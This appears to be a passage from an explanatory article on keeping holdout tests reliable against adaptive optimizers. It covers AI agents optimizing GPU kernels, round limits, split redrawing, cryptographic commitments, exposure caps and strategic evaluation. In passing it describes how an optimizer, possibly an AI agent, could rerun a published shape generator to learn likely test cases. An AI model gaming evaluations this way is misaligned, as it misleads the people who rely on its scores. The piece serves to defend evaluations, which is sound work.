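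Younesian and colleagues ran the original and the optimized program on the same new shapes. If both failed, the shape was probably outside what the original could handle. If only the optimized program failed, the agent had broken something. For every agent that improved existing code, at least 91% of the programs that had worked on the new shapes still worked after the changes. When agents wrote GPU code from scratch, the figure was between 60% and 90%, depending on the agent. The researchers attribute these failures to code that assumes particular dimensions.

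AMD's *Evaluate kernels on held-out shapes* (2026) explains how to run the test. Someone has to start it by hand after the agent finishes, so the results can't influence the search. The software saves the shapes in a folder that it keeps out of the shared code repository.

The choice of shapes is weaker. An AI agent running Claude Opus 4.6 picked them from six categories, including very large sizes, lopsided ones, realistic ones and awkward numbers such as 37, 131 and 4,003. The awkward numbers differ from the visible tests, since every visible dimension is a power of two in a sample task that Younesian and colleagues describe on AMD's blog. But Opus 4.6 also powered some of the agents under test, and AMD published the script that generates the shapes, so an optimizer could run it repeatedly to see which shapes come up most often.

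AMD could fix this by keeping the six categories and drawing the values within each with a random-number generator. It would also need more than eight shapes, because eight random draws would catch a fault that affects a tenth of the population only 57% of the time.

### Limit the number of rounds

The final holdout should give the optimizer no feedback. If the makers want to check progress during the search, the tester can set aside a second pool and agree beforehand how many replies to give and how detailed they will be. Thresholdout or the Ladder can make that pool last longer. Setting aside the second pool leaves fewer cases for the final test.

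Limiting the number of *rounds* also helps. In each round, the optimizer submits a batch of candidates and sees no results until the whole batch is finished. Suppose the tester has 10,000 photographs and the optimizer has 1,000 candidates to test. In ten rounds of 100 candidates, each round can use 1,000 fresh photographs, and the margin of error is 7.3 points even if the tester reports full scores. In two rounds of 500, with 5,000 fresh photographs each, it is 3.3 points. The margin was 19 points when the optimizer submitted candidates one at a time and got only yes-or-no replies. The drawback of using fewer rounds is that the optimizer can learn from its results less often.

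*Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis*, which first appeared in 2024, presents AdaptFun, a tool that counts rounds by analyzing an analyst's code. It traces which questions depend on earlier answers, handles loops, and calculates an upper limit on the longest chain of dependent questions. In one 502-line program with 326 questions, it found only 12 rounds. It gave a close limit for most of 25 test programs but took too long on three with complicated nested loops.

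The number of rounds helps a tester choose how to protect the holdout. In an analysis with 1,000 questions in the first round and one in the second, splitting the data reduced the typical error from 0.050 to 0.028. In an analysis with 1,000 rounds, splitting barely helped, but adding noise reduced the error from 0.216 to 0.014.

AdaptFun works on analyses whose steps are written out in advance. A language model decides what to try next as it goes, so the tester has to enforce the limit by holding back results until each batch is complete.

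### Fresh cases or comparable scores?

Drawing new cases for every round prevents the optimizer from slowly learning one fixed set, but it makes scores harder to compare. If two filters each succeed on about 80% of photographs and the tester scores them on different sets of 1,000, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 1.8 points. If the tester scores both on the same 1,000 photographs and their results differ on 5% of them, the standard error is 0.7 points. A tester can have both advantages by drawing a fresh set each round and running both the new candidate and the current best on it, though this doubles the number of runs.

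Nagler, Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization*, studied a form of redrawing that needs no new data. They tuned four kinds of model on tabular data, trying 500 settings in each search. Some searches used the same fifth of the data to validate every setting, and others used a new random fifth for each setting. They then tested the chosen model on 5,000 cases not used in the search.

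Redrawing the split usually led to a clearly better choice. It did about as well as fixed five-fold cross-validation, which trains five models for every setting instead of one. With a fixed split, a lucky set of validation cases can favour a whole group of similar settings, and redrawing makes that less likely. But when one setting is clearly best, redrawing only adds noise to the comparison. Redrawing made little difference to cross-validation, which already uses every case, and it usually made results worse on small datasets when the score was log loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes.

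This is good evidence that redrawing can help an optimizer choose well. Redrawing doesn't make the winning validation score trustworthy, though, because all the splits come from the same data and the optimizer still picks the highest score. Gallego leaves the effect of changing the held-out configuration between rounds to later work.

### Commit to the cases before the test

Secret cases are harder to guess, but outsiders can't repeat the test or tell whether the tester swapped the cases after seeing the candidate. A *cryptographic commitment* lets outsiders detect a swap. The tester combines the list of cases with a long random number, calculates a short code from the two and publishes only the code. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) explains that the code reveals nothing about the list and that the tester can't feasibly find a different list that matches it. After the test,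 the tester publishes the list and the random number so that anyone can check them against the code.

The random number is essential on a short axis. Without it, an optimizer could calculate the code for each of the filter's 3,801 widths and see which one matched.

A commitment shows that the tester didn't change the cases, but not that the tester drew them fairly. For that, the tester can use a public source of randomness, such as a lottery draw. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes an existing procedure for choosing committee members this way. The organizers publish the list of eligible people before the random numbers exist. The filter's tester could do the same:

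1. Publish the population, the distribution, the number of draws and the rule for passing.
2. Have the makers publish a checksum of the finished filter, a short code that would change if they altered it.
3. Wait for a lottery draw that takes place after step 2, and use its numbers to generate the widths.
4. Run the test once, then publish the widths and all the results.

The widths don't exist until the filter is finished, so no one has to keep them secret, and anyone can repeat the whole test afterwards. But the tester can't reuse those widths as a holdout for later versions of the filter.

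*FLMNet* (2026) applies part of this procedure to models that predict ad clicks. Before opening the test data, its researchers listed every model they would report, with a checksum for each, and stated how they would interpret the result. Their software blocked tests of any model that didn't match the list. It allowed only one test but enforced that limit only within one folder, so the guarantee also depended on the researchers not running the test elsewhere. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes recording commitments to benchmark scores on a blockchain, so that outsiders could trust a reported score without rerunning the test.

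A tester can't generate good handwritten questions from lottery numbers, so *Verifiable Random Sampling* suggests committing to the whole private collection and letting a later public random value decide which questions to reveal. Outsiders can inspect that sample while the rest stays secret.

A developer may not want to hand over the candidate model, and a tester may not want to send private questions to the developer's computers. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a system that uses encrypted memory to keep each side's material from the other. Its first live use was a test of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a private safety benchmark. The system protects the questions during the test, but outsiders still have to trust that the questions are good.

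### Retire cases that too many people have seen

School and admissions testing faced a similar problem when it moved to computers. A computerized adaptive test selects each question based on the person's earlier answers. Without a limit, it keeps selecting the most informative questions, and people who have taken the test can reveal them to future test takers. Test designers therefore use *item-exposure control*, which limits the share of test takers who see any one question. Gallego cites this as a precedent for protecting held-out configurations.

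Suppose each test has 30 questions and someone has learned 50 questions from earlier test takers. If each of the 50 appears in half of all tests, that person can expect to recognise 25 questions. If the designers cap each question's exposure at 20% of tests, the expected number is at most 10. This calculation has the same form as the earlier bound L·μ_max. With the cap, the test has to use less informative questions more often and needs a larger collection.

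An optimizer can retake a test far more often than a student can, and it keeps a record of every result. The tester should therefore count how many of the results given to the optimizer depended on each case, and retire a case once its count reaches a limit set in advance. Retired cases can still be used as public examples.

### What if the tester has missed an axis?

Keeping every question secret doesn't help if the test omits something important. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models a tester who knows only some of the tasks that matter to society, and a developer who may know others. If the tester publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer does best by concentrating on those. Truong and colleagues prove that no such set can guarantee the best result for society if it leaves out some of the tasks that matter, since a different model might be much better at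 the missing ones.

One suggestion is to keep the set of possible tasks private and test on one chosen at random. The developer then has to prepare for any task it thinks the tester might choose. For example, if the developers of an image filter think the test might include rotated photographs, they have a reason to make the filter handle them, even if the tester has never thought of rotation.

How well secrecy works depends on what the developer expects to be tested. In the model, society loses little if the developer expects each task to be tested about as often as it matters in real life. But if the developer correctly guesses that the tester only varies width, secrecy gives the developer no reason to work on anything else.

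Repeated tests also reveal what the tester tends to choose. Truong and colleagues give an upper limit on the resulting loss. After m tasks have been revealed, the limit is m/(m + F) of its maximum, where F is the number of tasks that matter. With 400 such tasks and four revealed per round, the limit reaches half its maximum after 100 rounds. Revealing one per round instead keeps it to a fifth over the same 100 rounds, but roughly doubles the score's standard error.

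The tester can counter this by finding and filling gaps, using audits and user reports of failures the test didn't predict. Truong and colleagues simulated this with 400 tasks based on a language-model benchmark, where the tester initially knew about only four of eight skills. The loss kept growing when the tester never added anything, but rose and then fell when the tester kept correcting gaps. The worst results came from revealing many tasks and updating slowly, which they say is how many benchmarks operate by default.

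The simulation assumes that developers respond to incentives as the model predicts, so it isn't evidence of how real companies behave. Regular updates may also be hard to sustain. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a well-known collection of language-model tests, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers published hundreds every year.
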